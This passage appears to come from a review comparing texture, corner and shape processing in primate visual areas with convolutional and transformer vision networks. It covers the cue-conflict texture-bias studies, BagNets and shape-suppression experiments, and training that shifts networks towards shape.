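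V2 is also sensitive to texture. Freeman, Ziemba and colleagues (2013), in *A functional and perceptual signature of the second visual area in primates*, synthesised images that reproduce the statistics of natural textures. They used Portilla and Simoncelli's texture model, which can produce two versions of each texture. *Neuronal and Behavioral Responses to Naturalistic Texture Images in Macaque Monkeys* (2024) describes the procedure. A "noise" image matches only the texture's spectrum, meaning how much it contains of each stripe width and direction. A "naturalistic" image also matches the statistics of how filters respond together. A modulation index compares a neuron's responses $r$ to the two versions:

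$$M=\frac{r_{\text{naturalistic}}-r_{\text{noise}}}{r_{\text{naturalistic}}+r_{\text{noise}}}$$

A neuron that fires 12 times for the naturalistic image and 8 times for the noise has an index of 0.2. Across 15 texture families, most V2 neurons responded more strongly to the naturalistic images, while V1 neurons had lower indices. Freeman and colleagues found that the strength of V2 responses, but not V1 responses, predicted how well people could detect the structure in each texture.

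V2's preference for naturalistic textures may not require a special texture mechanism. *Primate V2 Receptive Fields Derived from Anatomically Identified Large-Scale V1 Inputs* (2024) modelled V2 cells as weighted sums of V1 inputs and tested them on 97 texture families. Like real V2 cells, the model cells responded more robustly to naturalistic textures than V1 cells did. Real V2 neurons show the preference from the start of their response, whereas V1 neurons show it only in the later part, so it may reach V1 through feedback from V2.

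V2 thus responds to both angles and textures, much as conv2d2 in InceptionV1 has both corner and texture detectors. Neither system seems to have a corner stage followed by a texture stage. However, a neuron that prefers naturalistic images is not necessarily a texture detector. Such images contain contours and junctions that the noise lacks, so a neuron that needs a corner in one exact place could also respond more to them on average. To tell these two kinds of neuron apart, researchers would have to shift the texture within the receptive field, as Cadena and colleagues did in effect with their synthetic images for VGG-19.

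### Curvature in V4

Anitha Pasupathy and Charles Connor studied the next stage, V4. Pasupathy (2006) reports that V4 neurons are systematically tuned to the direction and sharpness of angles and curves, even when an angle or curve appears alone in the receptive field.

In *Curvature-processing domains in primate V4* (2020), researchers imaged the surface of the cortex in anaesthetised macaques while outlines of circles and triangles drifted across a screen. They saw some patches in V4 that preferred circles and others that preferred triangles, but no such patches in V1 or V2. The method can only detect neurons with similar preferences that lie close together, so this result does not establish that a curve stage follows the corner stage. An earlier study by Jay Hegdé and David Van Essen, which Lee and colleagues summarise, found V2 neurons that respond best to circles and arcs. V4 may differ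 from V2 as much in how such neurons are grouped as in which shapes they prefer.

Machida, Shishikura and colleagues (2024), in *Representation of Natural Contours by a Neural Population in Monkey V4*, used contours from natural images and found a substantial number of V4 neurons tuned to two or more features, such as curvature and whether the contour is closed. Calling such a neuron a "curve neuron" therefore leaves out part of what it encodes, and the same is often true of labels for channels in a network.

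### Matching layers to brain areas

Other studies compare whole layers with whole areas. In *Deep Neural Networks Reveal a Gradient in the Complexity of Neural Representations*, Güçlü and van Gerven (2015) used a convolutional network to predict brain scans of people looking at photographs. For each small volume of cortex, they found the layer whose activations gave the best predictions. Early layers tended to do best in V1, and deeper layers in areas further along the ventral stream.

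This correspondence is real, but we can't infer much from it about its cause. Receptive fields get larger in later layers of the network and in later visual areas of the brain, so a layer with small receptive fields is likely to match an area with small ones, whatever patterns its channels detect. When a layer predicts V2 responses well, we also can't tell from that alone whether corners, textures or something else in the layer produced the prediction.

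The predictions also leave a lot unexplained. In an experiment cited by LeCun and colleagues, a network's high-level units explained half of the variance in the activity of sets of 160 neurons from monkey inferotemporal cortex.

### Corners learned without labels

Lee and colleagues wanted to know whether a network would learn corners simply from the statistics of photographs. They took 100,000 patches, each 14 pixels square, from 2,000 natural images, and trained a model that learns to account for the pixels with a layer of hidden units. Then they froze that layer and trained a second one on its activity. Neither layer received any labels. The objective for each layer was to minimise

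$$-\sum_{l}\log P(v^{(l)})+\lambda\sum_j\big(p-\bar h_j\big)^2$$

Here $v^{(l)}$ is the input from patch $l$, $\bar h_j$ is the average activity of hidden unit $j$, and $p$ is a small target for that average. The first term favors parameters that make the training data probable. The second makes the units *sparse*, meaning that each is active for only a few patches.

The first layer learned edge filters like those of simple cells. The second combined these into longer contours, corners and junctions. Lee and colleagues tested the second layer with the angles that Ito and Komatsu had shown to monkeys, leaving out units that did not respond strongly to edges or corners. Angles between 60 and 120 degrees produced the peak response in 17 per cent of the units, compared with 22 per cent of the V2 neurons. In the same kind of model trained without the sparsity term, the figure was 2 per cent.

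The difference between 17 and 2 per cent must come from what the units learned, not from growing receptive fields. Every unit in both layers had access to the whole 14-pixel patch, and there was no pooling. The first layer learned edges although it had enough room for corners, and the second learned corners without seeing more of the image.

A second layer does not by itself produce corners. Hu, Qi and Zhang, in *Hierarchical K-Means Algorithm*, retrained the sparse model with different values of the activity target $p$. At $p=0.02$ the second-layer features looked like those of the first layer, and at $p=0.04$ they looked like corners and other combinations of edges. Lee and colleagues had used 0.05 for their second layer, so their agreement with the macaque data depends partly on a well-chosen target. They conclude only that corners and junctions may be fundamental to the statistics of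 natural images, not that the cortex learns in the same way.

The paper reports no texture detectors, though its tests used only lines, angles, arcs and similar shapes. *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks for Scalable Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations* (2009) extends the approach to full-sized images, using three layers that it describes as learning edges, object parts and objects. This description also has no texture stage between edges and parts.

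### Textures from filters that nobody trained

The simpler explanation works much better for textures. *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks* (Bruna and Mallat, 2012) presents a convolutional network whose filters are all *wavelets* (small striped patterns at fixed sizes and orientations) chosen without training.

Suppose we want a description of a texture that stays the same when the texture shifts. Averaging a filter's output over the image removes position, but the positive and negative responses cancel and the average is always zero. The network therefore takes the size of each response and ignores its sign or phase before averaging:

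$$S_1(\lambda_1)=\operatorname*{avg}_u\,\big|x\star\psi_{\lambda_1}\big|(u)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $u$ a position, $\psi_{\lambda_1}$ a wavelet with a given size and orientation, and $\star$ stands for convolution. This tells us how much of each kind of stripe the image contains, but not whether the stripes are spread evenly or bunched together. To recover some of that information, a second layer applies wavelets to the response map before it is averaged:

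$$S_2(\lambda_1,\lambda_2)=\operatorname*{avg}_u\,\Big|\,\big|x\star\psi_{\lambda_1}\big|\star\psi_{\lambda_2}\Big|(u)$$

For example, suppose a first-layer filter gives responses of 1, 1, 1, 1 at four positions on even hatching and 2, 0, 2, 0 on clumped hatching. Both average 1, so the average first-layer response doesn't distinguish them. If a second filter subtracts each response from its neighbour, treating the row as a loop, the differences all have size 0 for the even hatching and size 2 for the clumped hatching, so their average size distinguishes the two.

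Bruna and Mallat made the same comparison with a photographed texture and a random one that had the same spectrum. They measured the squared distance from the photographed texture to the average of the random one, in units of the typical squared distance between a sample of the random texture and that average. The distance was 1 with first-layer measurements, which therefore could not distinguish the two textures, and 5 with second-layer measurements. The results differ because first-layer measurements depend mainly on relationships between pairs of pixels, while second-layer measurements depend on relationships among up to four. Julesz had already found that relationships between pairs of pixels are not enough to determine how a texture looks.

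The second layer matters less for ordinary textures. Bruna and Mallat tested a simple classifier on CUReT, a set of photographs of 61 materials under varying light and angles, with 46 training images for each material. The classifier's error rate was 17 per cent with raw pixels, 0.5 per cent with first-layer measurements and 0.2 per cent with both layers. Most materials evidently differ in their spectra as well, so the equal-spectrum pair is an unusually hard case.

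The same fixed filters also help with shapes. Adding the second layer cut errors on handwritten digits by about 30 per cent. Averaging over the whole image worked best for textures, but for digits it was better to average over windows 8 pixels wide, which preserves the rough position of each stroke. The width of the averaging largely determined whether the network represented texture or shape, and the filters made hardly any difference.

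A network may therefore be able to describe textures soon after its first layer simply because it has filters, rectification and a way to pool. Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues made convincing textures with random filters, which supports this. But these descriptions are spread over many channels and averaged at the end. The same components probably don't fully explain single texture units, since training made VGG-19's units more invariant than random ones.

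Bruna and Mallat expected photograph collections with varied object classes to need learned filters. They suggested using scattering, which has fixed filters, for the first two layers and training the rest.

### The order in which features form

The order in which features appear across layers need not be the order in which they develop during training. A fully trained network could detect textures in earlier layers and objects in later ones even if no unit switched from detecting one to detecting the other during training.

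Zeiler and Fergus saved their network at eight points in training, from the first pass through the training photographs (an *epoch*) to the 64th. For a random selection of channels, they reconstructed the pattern that produced the strongest response at each point. The lower layers stabilised within a few epochs, while the upper layers developed only after 40 to 50. This makes sense if upper layers build on lower ones, since a combination of features can't stabilise while those features are still changing.

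The evidence is only visual, though, and each picture shows the single strongest response. A small change in the weights can make a different photograph produce that response, and the picture then changes suddenly, as Zeiler and Fergus note. A channel in an upper layer might therefore seem to take longer to settle than it does.

Zhou and colleagues tracked conv5 of the AlexNet as it trained on Places205, using the labels from Network Dissection. Detectors for objects and parts began to emerge at about 10,000 training steps of 256 photographs each, or just over one epoch. One unit began to detect snowy mountains after only 2,446 steps, about a quarter of an epoch. These figures are compatible with the 40 to 50 epochs in the earlier study, because a layer can contain its first object detectors long before its features stop changing.

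The researchers found no sign that conv5 units become texture or material detectors before they become object or part detectors. Units changed in other ways. For example, two units detected roads before switching to cars and aeroplanes, which often appear on road-like surfaces. The standard sequence therefore doesn't describe how each unit changes during training. A conv5 unit already receives input from four layers of simpler features, so it need not pass through a texture stage of its own.

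The paper shows only the numbers of detectors over time and the histories of six units, so a few others could have had a brief texture stage that went unnoticed. When the researchers retrained an ImageNet network on places, one unit did pass through a texture label, though it had started as an object detector. It went from white dogs to "white", then to the texture "crystalline", and finally to waterfalls. Of the 117 conv5 units that changed their label in this experiment, 47 kept a similar shape, 31 a similar texture and 18 a similar colour.

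In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel and colleagues (2025) trained DINOv3 vision transformers and compared them with human brain recordings throughout training. The networks came to resemble early sensory areas first, and resembled later areas, including the prefrontal cortex, only after much more training. This order roughly parallels what Zeiler and Fergus saw, but the study compared whole networks with the brain, so it doesn't show whether textures come before objects in any one unit.

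### Observations that separate the explanations

Much of the evidence people cite for the compositional theory would look the same if growing receptive fields and pooling were responsible.

| Observation | Simple patterns combine into complex ones | Receptive fields and pooling are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Edges come first and objects last | Fits | Fits |
| Deeper layers match later brain areas | Fits | Fits |
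| Two layers of fixed filters can separate textures with equal spectra | Not predicted | Fits |
| Corners appear in a second layer that sees no more of the image | Fits | Does not fit |
| Trained units are more shift-invariant than random ones | Not predicted | Does not fit |
| Transformers that can use the whole image from the start still go from colours to objects | Fits | Does not fit |

The circuits in InceptionV1 also support the compositional theory for shapes, because the circle and diverging-lines units use the same inputs in opposite arrangements. But composition doesn't have to follow the standard order, since high-low frequency detectors build a kind of edge out of textures.

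Training also affects how many texture detectors a layer has. When Zhou and colleagues removed dropout, a technique that randomly switches units off during training, conv5 had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. The receptive fields and pooling steps had not changed, and accuracy fell only from about 50.0 to 49.2 per cent. So neither explanation accounts for the share of texture detectors in a layer unless it also includes how the network was trained.

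## Testing whether decisions rest on texture or shape

Researchers test whether a network's decisions rest on texture or shape by changing the image and observing the output. Even a complete count of the network's texture channels would not show what its decisions depend on. Suppose 100 texture channels and five shape channels all have an activation of 1. If a class score weights each texture channel by 0.01 and each shape channel by 1, the textures add 1 to the score and the shapes add 5. Texture channels can also help detect shapes. In InceptionV1, for example, some of them feed boundary detectors.

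### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made images that contain evidence for two classes. They began with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, clock and bottle. They also collected 48 texture images, three per category. For animals, these were close-ups of skin or fur. A bottle has no obvious texture, so for that category they used photographs crowded with bottles. They kept only images that all four of their networks classified correctly.

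Style transfer then combined an object with a texture by matching the texture image's Gram matrices while keeping deeper activations close to those of the object photograph. Each of the 16 × 16 category pairings had five images, for a total of 1,280. The analysis left out the 80 images whose object and texture came from the same category.

If a network names the shape category $n_s$ times and the texture category $n_t$ times, its shape bias is

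$$\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}$$

and its texture bias is the rest. Ten people saw the same images for a fifth of a second each and clicked on one of 16 icons.

| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| InceptionV1 | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

ResNet-50 is strongly biased towards texture here, although Cadena and colleagues found almost no phase-invariant units in its early layers. Someone who counted texture units in those layers would have wrongly predicted a weak texture bias.

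The percentages leave out the many images on which the answer matched neither category. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* gives the full figures for another ResNet-50, which named the shape on 11.7 per cent of the images, the texture on 48.4 per cent, and neither on 40 per cent. Its shape bias is therefore 11.7 ÷ 60.1, or 19.5 per cent.

Geirhos and colleagues also tested a simpler conflict between texture and shape by cutting a texture to the outline of an object and leaving the background white. The networks' texture bias was weaker on these images. The researchers considered the images harder to interpret because the two cues are less clearly separated, but the result suggests that the size of the bias depends partly on how the images are made.

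### Classifying from small patches

A network could prefer texture when forced to choose and still need shape for ordinary photographs. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, asked how well a network can do without any large shapes. They replaced many of ResNet-50's 3×3 filters with 1×1 filters, so that no unit sees more than a small square patch. The score for class $c$ is an average over all $N$ patches:

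$$\ell_c=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{p} w_c\cdot f(p)$$

Here $f(p)$ is a list of 2,048 features of patch $p$, and $w_c$ holds the weights for the class. The average does not depend on where the patches lie. Brendel and Bethge called these networks BagNets, after older methods that treated an image as an unordered bag of features.

They reported that the right class was among the top five predictions 87.6 per cent of the time with patches 33 pixels wide. With 17-pixel patches, the figure was 80.5 per cent, about the same as AlexNet's. Geirhos and colleagues then tested BagNets on Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which every photograph has the style of a randomly chosen painting, so its texture no longer indicates the class. The table shows their top-five accuracies, with each network trained and tested on the same kind of image.

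| Network | ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0% | 10.0% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |

A 9-pixel patch covers less than a fifth of one per cent of the image, so ImageNet clearly doesn't require a network to learn the outlines of objects. Ordinary networks may still use them, however. To find out, Brendel and Bethge masked patches of a photograph, first one at a time and then all together. If a network adds up local evidence, the effects of masking each patch should sum to the effect of masking them all. In VGG-16 they nearly did once the patches were more than about 30 pixels wide, while deeper networks showed more interaction between distant parts of the image. VGG-16 also kept most of its accuracy (79.4 per cent, down from 90.1) on photographs scrambled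 by texture synthesis. This test slightly favours VGG-16, because the synthesis preserves the Gram statistics of a network's hidden layers.

All this is evidence that decisions rest on small features, which need not be textures. The most informative patches for flamingos showed their beaks. The patches for the tench, a large fish, often showed human fingers, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera.

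### Information that the output doesn't use

Another approach is to measure how much shape and texture information each layer contains. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias* froze networks trained on ImageNet and trained simple classifiers to name the shape or the texture of a cue-conflict image from one layer's activations. Guessing would be right 6.25 per cent of the time.

At AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the classifiers identified shape 77.9 per cent of the time and texture 65.6 per cent. They identified shape more often than texture in all the convolutional layers, yet AlexNet's own classifications favour texture. Shape information declined in the fully connected layers, while texture information grew. In ResNet-50, the classifiers identified shape 66.2 per cent of the time just before the final pooling and less often after it, so this network also discards some shape information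 in its last steps.

Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, estimated how much of each layer encodes shape and how much encodes texture. They repainted photographs with five textures and formed pairs that shared either the object or the texture. If a channel's responses to the two images in a pair correlate strongly, the channel probably encodes what the images share. The researchers added up these correlations over each layer and converted the totals into shares of the layer.

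In ResNet-50, the texture share fell from 42.2 per cent in the first stage to 33.8 per cent in the fifth, while the shape share rose from 12.5 to 17.0 per cent. In AlexNet's convolutional layers, the texture share also started at its highest and declined, so neither network had a texture peak in the middle. The absolute figures are not very reliable, however. A BagNet with 9-pixel patches had 276 "shape" channels out of 2,048, compared with 349 for ResNet-50, even though its patches are too small to capture an object's outline. Most of ResNet-50's 349 may therefore reflect small contours or the way the method divides up a layer.

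Switching channels off should be more revealing. Islam and colleagues set to zero the 300 most shape-specific channels in ResNet-50's last stage and, separately, the 300 most texture-specific. They measured the effect on a small added network that labels every pixel with an object class, not on ResNet-50's own classifications. The overlap with the correct labels fell from 50.9 per cent to 38.0 without the shape channels and 37.6 without the texture channels. Switching off 300 channels specific to neither cue lowered it to 40.0, so the choice of channels made little difference. Switching off AlexNet's "spiralled" channel did change some of that network's own classifications, but that was only one channel. A better test would be to switch off every texture channel in a middle layer, then every curve channel, and record how the network classifies cue-conflict images each time.

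### Suppressing one cue at a time

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) objects to the cue-conflict test itself. A forced choice between two cues ignores colour, and it shows the more conspicuous cue, which may not be the one the network needs for ordinary photographs. The paper also criticises the images, because the "texture" of a chair contains pieces of chairs and so includes colour and local shape. Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, which gives texture an advantage in a network that sums evidence over positions. The icons on the human response screen were silhouettes, which may have nudged people towards shape.

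The point about the background seems the most serious, and the weaker bias found with white backgrounds in 2018 supports it. The icons can't have affected the networks, and they probably don't explain much of the human result either, since people still showed a substantial shape bias when told to answer by texture.

Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained, instead of setting cues against each other. They used 800 ImageNet photographs from 16 categories. They disrupted global shape by cutting each photograph into a 3×3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and local shape by doing the same with a 6×6 grid, whose pieces are about 37 pixels wide. They weakened texture with an edge-preserving bilateral filter and removed colour by converting the photographs to grey. Twenty people did the same task, choosing from written category names instead of icons.

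The table gives accuracy as a percentage of each network's or group's accuracy on the original photographs.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 (newer convolutional design) | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
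| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| MobileNetV3 (compact convolutional) | 79.5 | 21.7 | 76.1 | 85.9 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and that modern training methods and architectures can reduce this reliance. The two ResNet-50s have the same architecture, so the difference between their scores of 27.6 and 61.8 must come from training. But EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 remained fragile despite their elaborate training. CLIP's results were the closest to those of people.

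In a separate test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, disrupting local shape again hurt performance more than weakening texture in 88 per cent of them. Classes that depended unusually little on local shape included zebra, spider's web, guacamole and stone wall, as expected if the method works. But networks trained on aerial and satellite photographs depended much more on texture, and several trained on medical images depended heavily on colour.

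The comparison between shape and texture has a weakness because the shuffle removed more shape than the filter removed texture. The researchers measured that a nearly identical bilateral filter left 52 per cent of the original texture, whereas the 6×6 shuffle left only 18 per cent of the shape. ResNet-50 therefore lost more accuracy under the manipulation that removed more of its target cue. Further tests with a stronger blur, which left about 35 per cent of the texture, gave similar overall patterns, so the conclusion may well hold. The comparisons between networks are safer, since every network saw the same images.

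Shuffling also creates false edges where the pieces meet. To check their effect, Burgert and colleagues drew the seams of an 8×8 shuffle over intact photographs. ResNet-50 with basic training kept 54 per cent of its accuracy on these images and 7 per cent on the shuffled ones, so the seams cause much of the harm but not all of it. With modern training it kept 55 and 34 per cent, so the improvement on shuffled images did not come from greater tolerance of seams.

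### A reply from 2026

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, share many of these doubts about cue conflict. When they asked people to identify the textures in the original images, agreement was only 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They also point out that a network with 8 per cent accuracy on shape and 2 per cent on texture gets the same bias score as one with 80 per cent on shape and 20 per cent on texture.

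But they also criticise the suppression method for not fully accounting for low-level texture cues. Their alternative uses separate images for each cue, with ten categories that people recognise by shape, such as hourglass, and ten by texture, such as brain coral. A network scores 1 if it ranks the right label first, 1/2 if it ranks it second, and so on. ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49 on this test, compared with 0.77 on cue conflict.

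The score of 0.49 is consistent with Burgert and colleagues' view that the original bias was exaggerated, but it is not a neutral measurement of how ResNet-50 treats photographs. The test uses categories chosen for having either an especially distinctive texture or an especially distinctive shape, so a network that handles both kinds well will score near one half. The test shows that ResNet-50 can use either cue, but not which one it uses when a photograph contains both.

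### Training a network to use shape

Convolution does not by itself make a network prefer texture. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias*, AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name a large letter made of small letters at least as accurately as the small ones. ImageNet training, however, usually uses random crops, which often cut off an object's outline but leave its texture. Using central crops instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5 to 28.4 per cent. Larger random crops, together with colour distortion, blur, noise and longer training, raised it to 62.2 per cent but lowered ImageNet accuracy from 76.6 to 71.1 per cent. Training on Stylized-ImageNet had a larger effect, raising ResNet-50's shape bias from 22 to 81 per cent.

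In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet-50 on images that imitate how human eyesight matures. The images begin blurred, with weak colour and only the strongest contrasts, and gradually become clearer, following measurements of people's vision from birth to age 25. The images came from ecoset, which contains 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories.

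| Training | Shape bias | Accuracy on ecoset |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.34 | 63.0% |
| Developmental, favouring accuracy | 0.70 | 65.0% |
| Developmental, balanced | 0.83 | about 59% |

A third version, tuned for shape, reached 0.90. Contrast mattered more than blur. In a separate comparison, developing contrast alone gave a shape bias of 0.73, while developing sharpness alone gave 0.41. Presenting the same stages in random order produced a weaker bias.

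Most of these scores come from the disputed cue-conflict images, so a second test is useful. Lu and colleagues tested networks on pictures of scenes whose contents form a larger abstract shape. An ordinary ResNet-50 identified the shape 8.7 per cent of the time, one trained on style-transferred images 14.3 per cent, and the shape-tuned developmental network 36.2 per cent. The benefit of developmental training therefore seems to extend beyond cue-conflict images.

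The low figure for style-transfer training fits the results in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025). The researchers generated sets of 16 square pieces that form one animal or object, such as a wolf, in one arrangement and a different one, such as an elephant, in another. A network gets credit only if it recognises both, which would happen by chance about 1 per cent of the time. BagNets scored near chance. Training on stylised images greatly raised the cue-conflict shape bias but barely changed this score. Evidently, a network can move from texture towards shape on the cue-conflict measure without getting much better at recognising how the parts of an object fit together.

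### Where local shape ends and texture begins

Much of the disagreement comes from features that are neither an outline nor a fine surface pattern. Geirhos and colleagues define texture by its constant statistics, so a single bottle is a shape and a crowd of bottles is a texture. Burgert and colleagues count the contours of parts as local shape, and repetitive patterns and fine surface detail as texture. Kim and colleagues distinguish texture from shape by whether a pattern repeats. Under all three definitions, a single corner counts as shape, but corners that recur across a surface can be part of a texture.

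The experiments don't follow these definitions exactly. The table shows how each should treat four features, given how it works.

| Feature | Style transfer copies it from | 6×6 shuffle | Bilateral filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline of a cat | the object image | breaks it | keeps it |
| Short fur | the texture image | mostly keeps it | weakens it |
| One eye or corner | either image | keeps it if it lies within one piece | keeps it if the contrast is strong |
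| Bold mesh with narrow gaps | the texture image | mostly keeps it | mostly keeps it |

Eyes and corners can produce conflicting results in these tests. A Gram matrix discards only position, so style transfer can carry corners over from the texture image, and a network that responds to them then appears to prefer texture. If the same network loses accuracy when shuffling cuts through those corners, it appears to rely on local shape. The results of 2018 and 2025 could therefore both come from the same features. The tests could also miss a network's reliance on the bold mesh, because such a network would lose almost no accuracy in either suppression test and would seem to need neither cue.

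The size of features is easier to measure than the difference between shape and texture. ResNet-50 with basic training kept 92 per cent of its accuracy when Burgert and colleagues shuffled pieces 112 pixels wide, 55 per cent with 56-pixel pieces and 7 per cent with 28-pixel pieces. The seams between pieces account for part of the loss, but many of the features the network needs are probably a few dozen pixels across. A feature 33 pixels wide, the size of the largest BagNet patch, would rarely stay intact in the 6×6 shuffle, since only about 2 per cent of 33-pixel windows lie within a single piece. The BagNet and suppression results are therefore quite compatible.

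Features of that size would fit the receptive fields of VGG-19's conv3 layers, which are 24 to 48 pixels wide. Cadena and colleagues found both the grid unit and the circle unit in those layers, so we can't tell from size alone which kind of feature a decision depends on.
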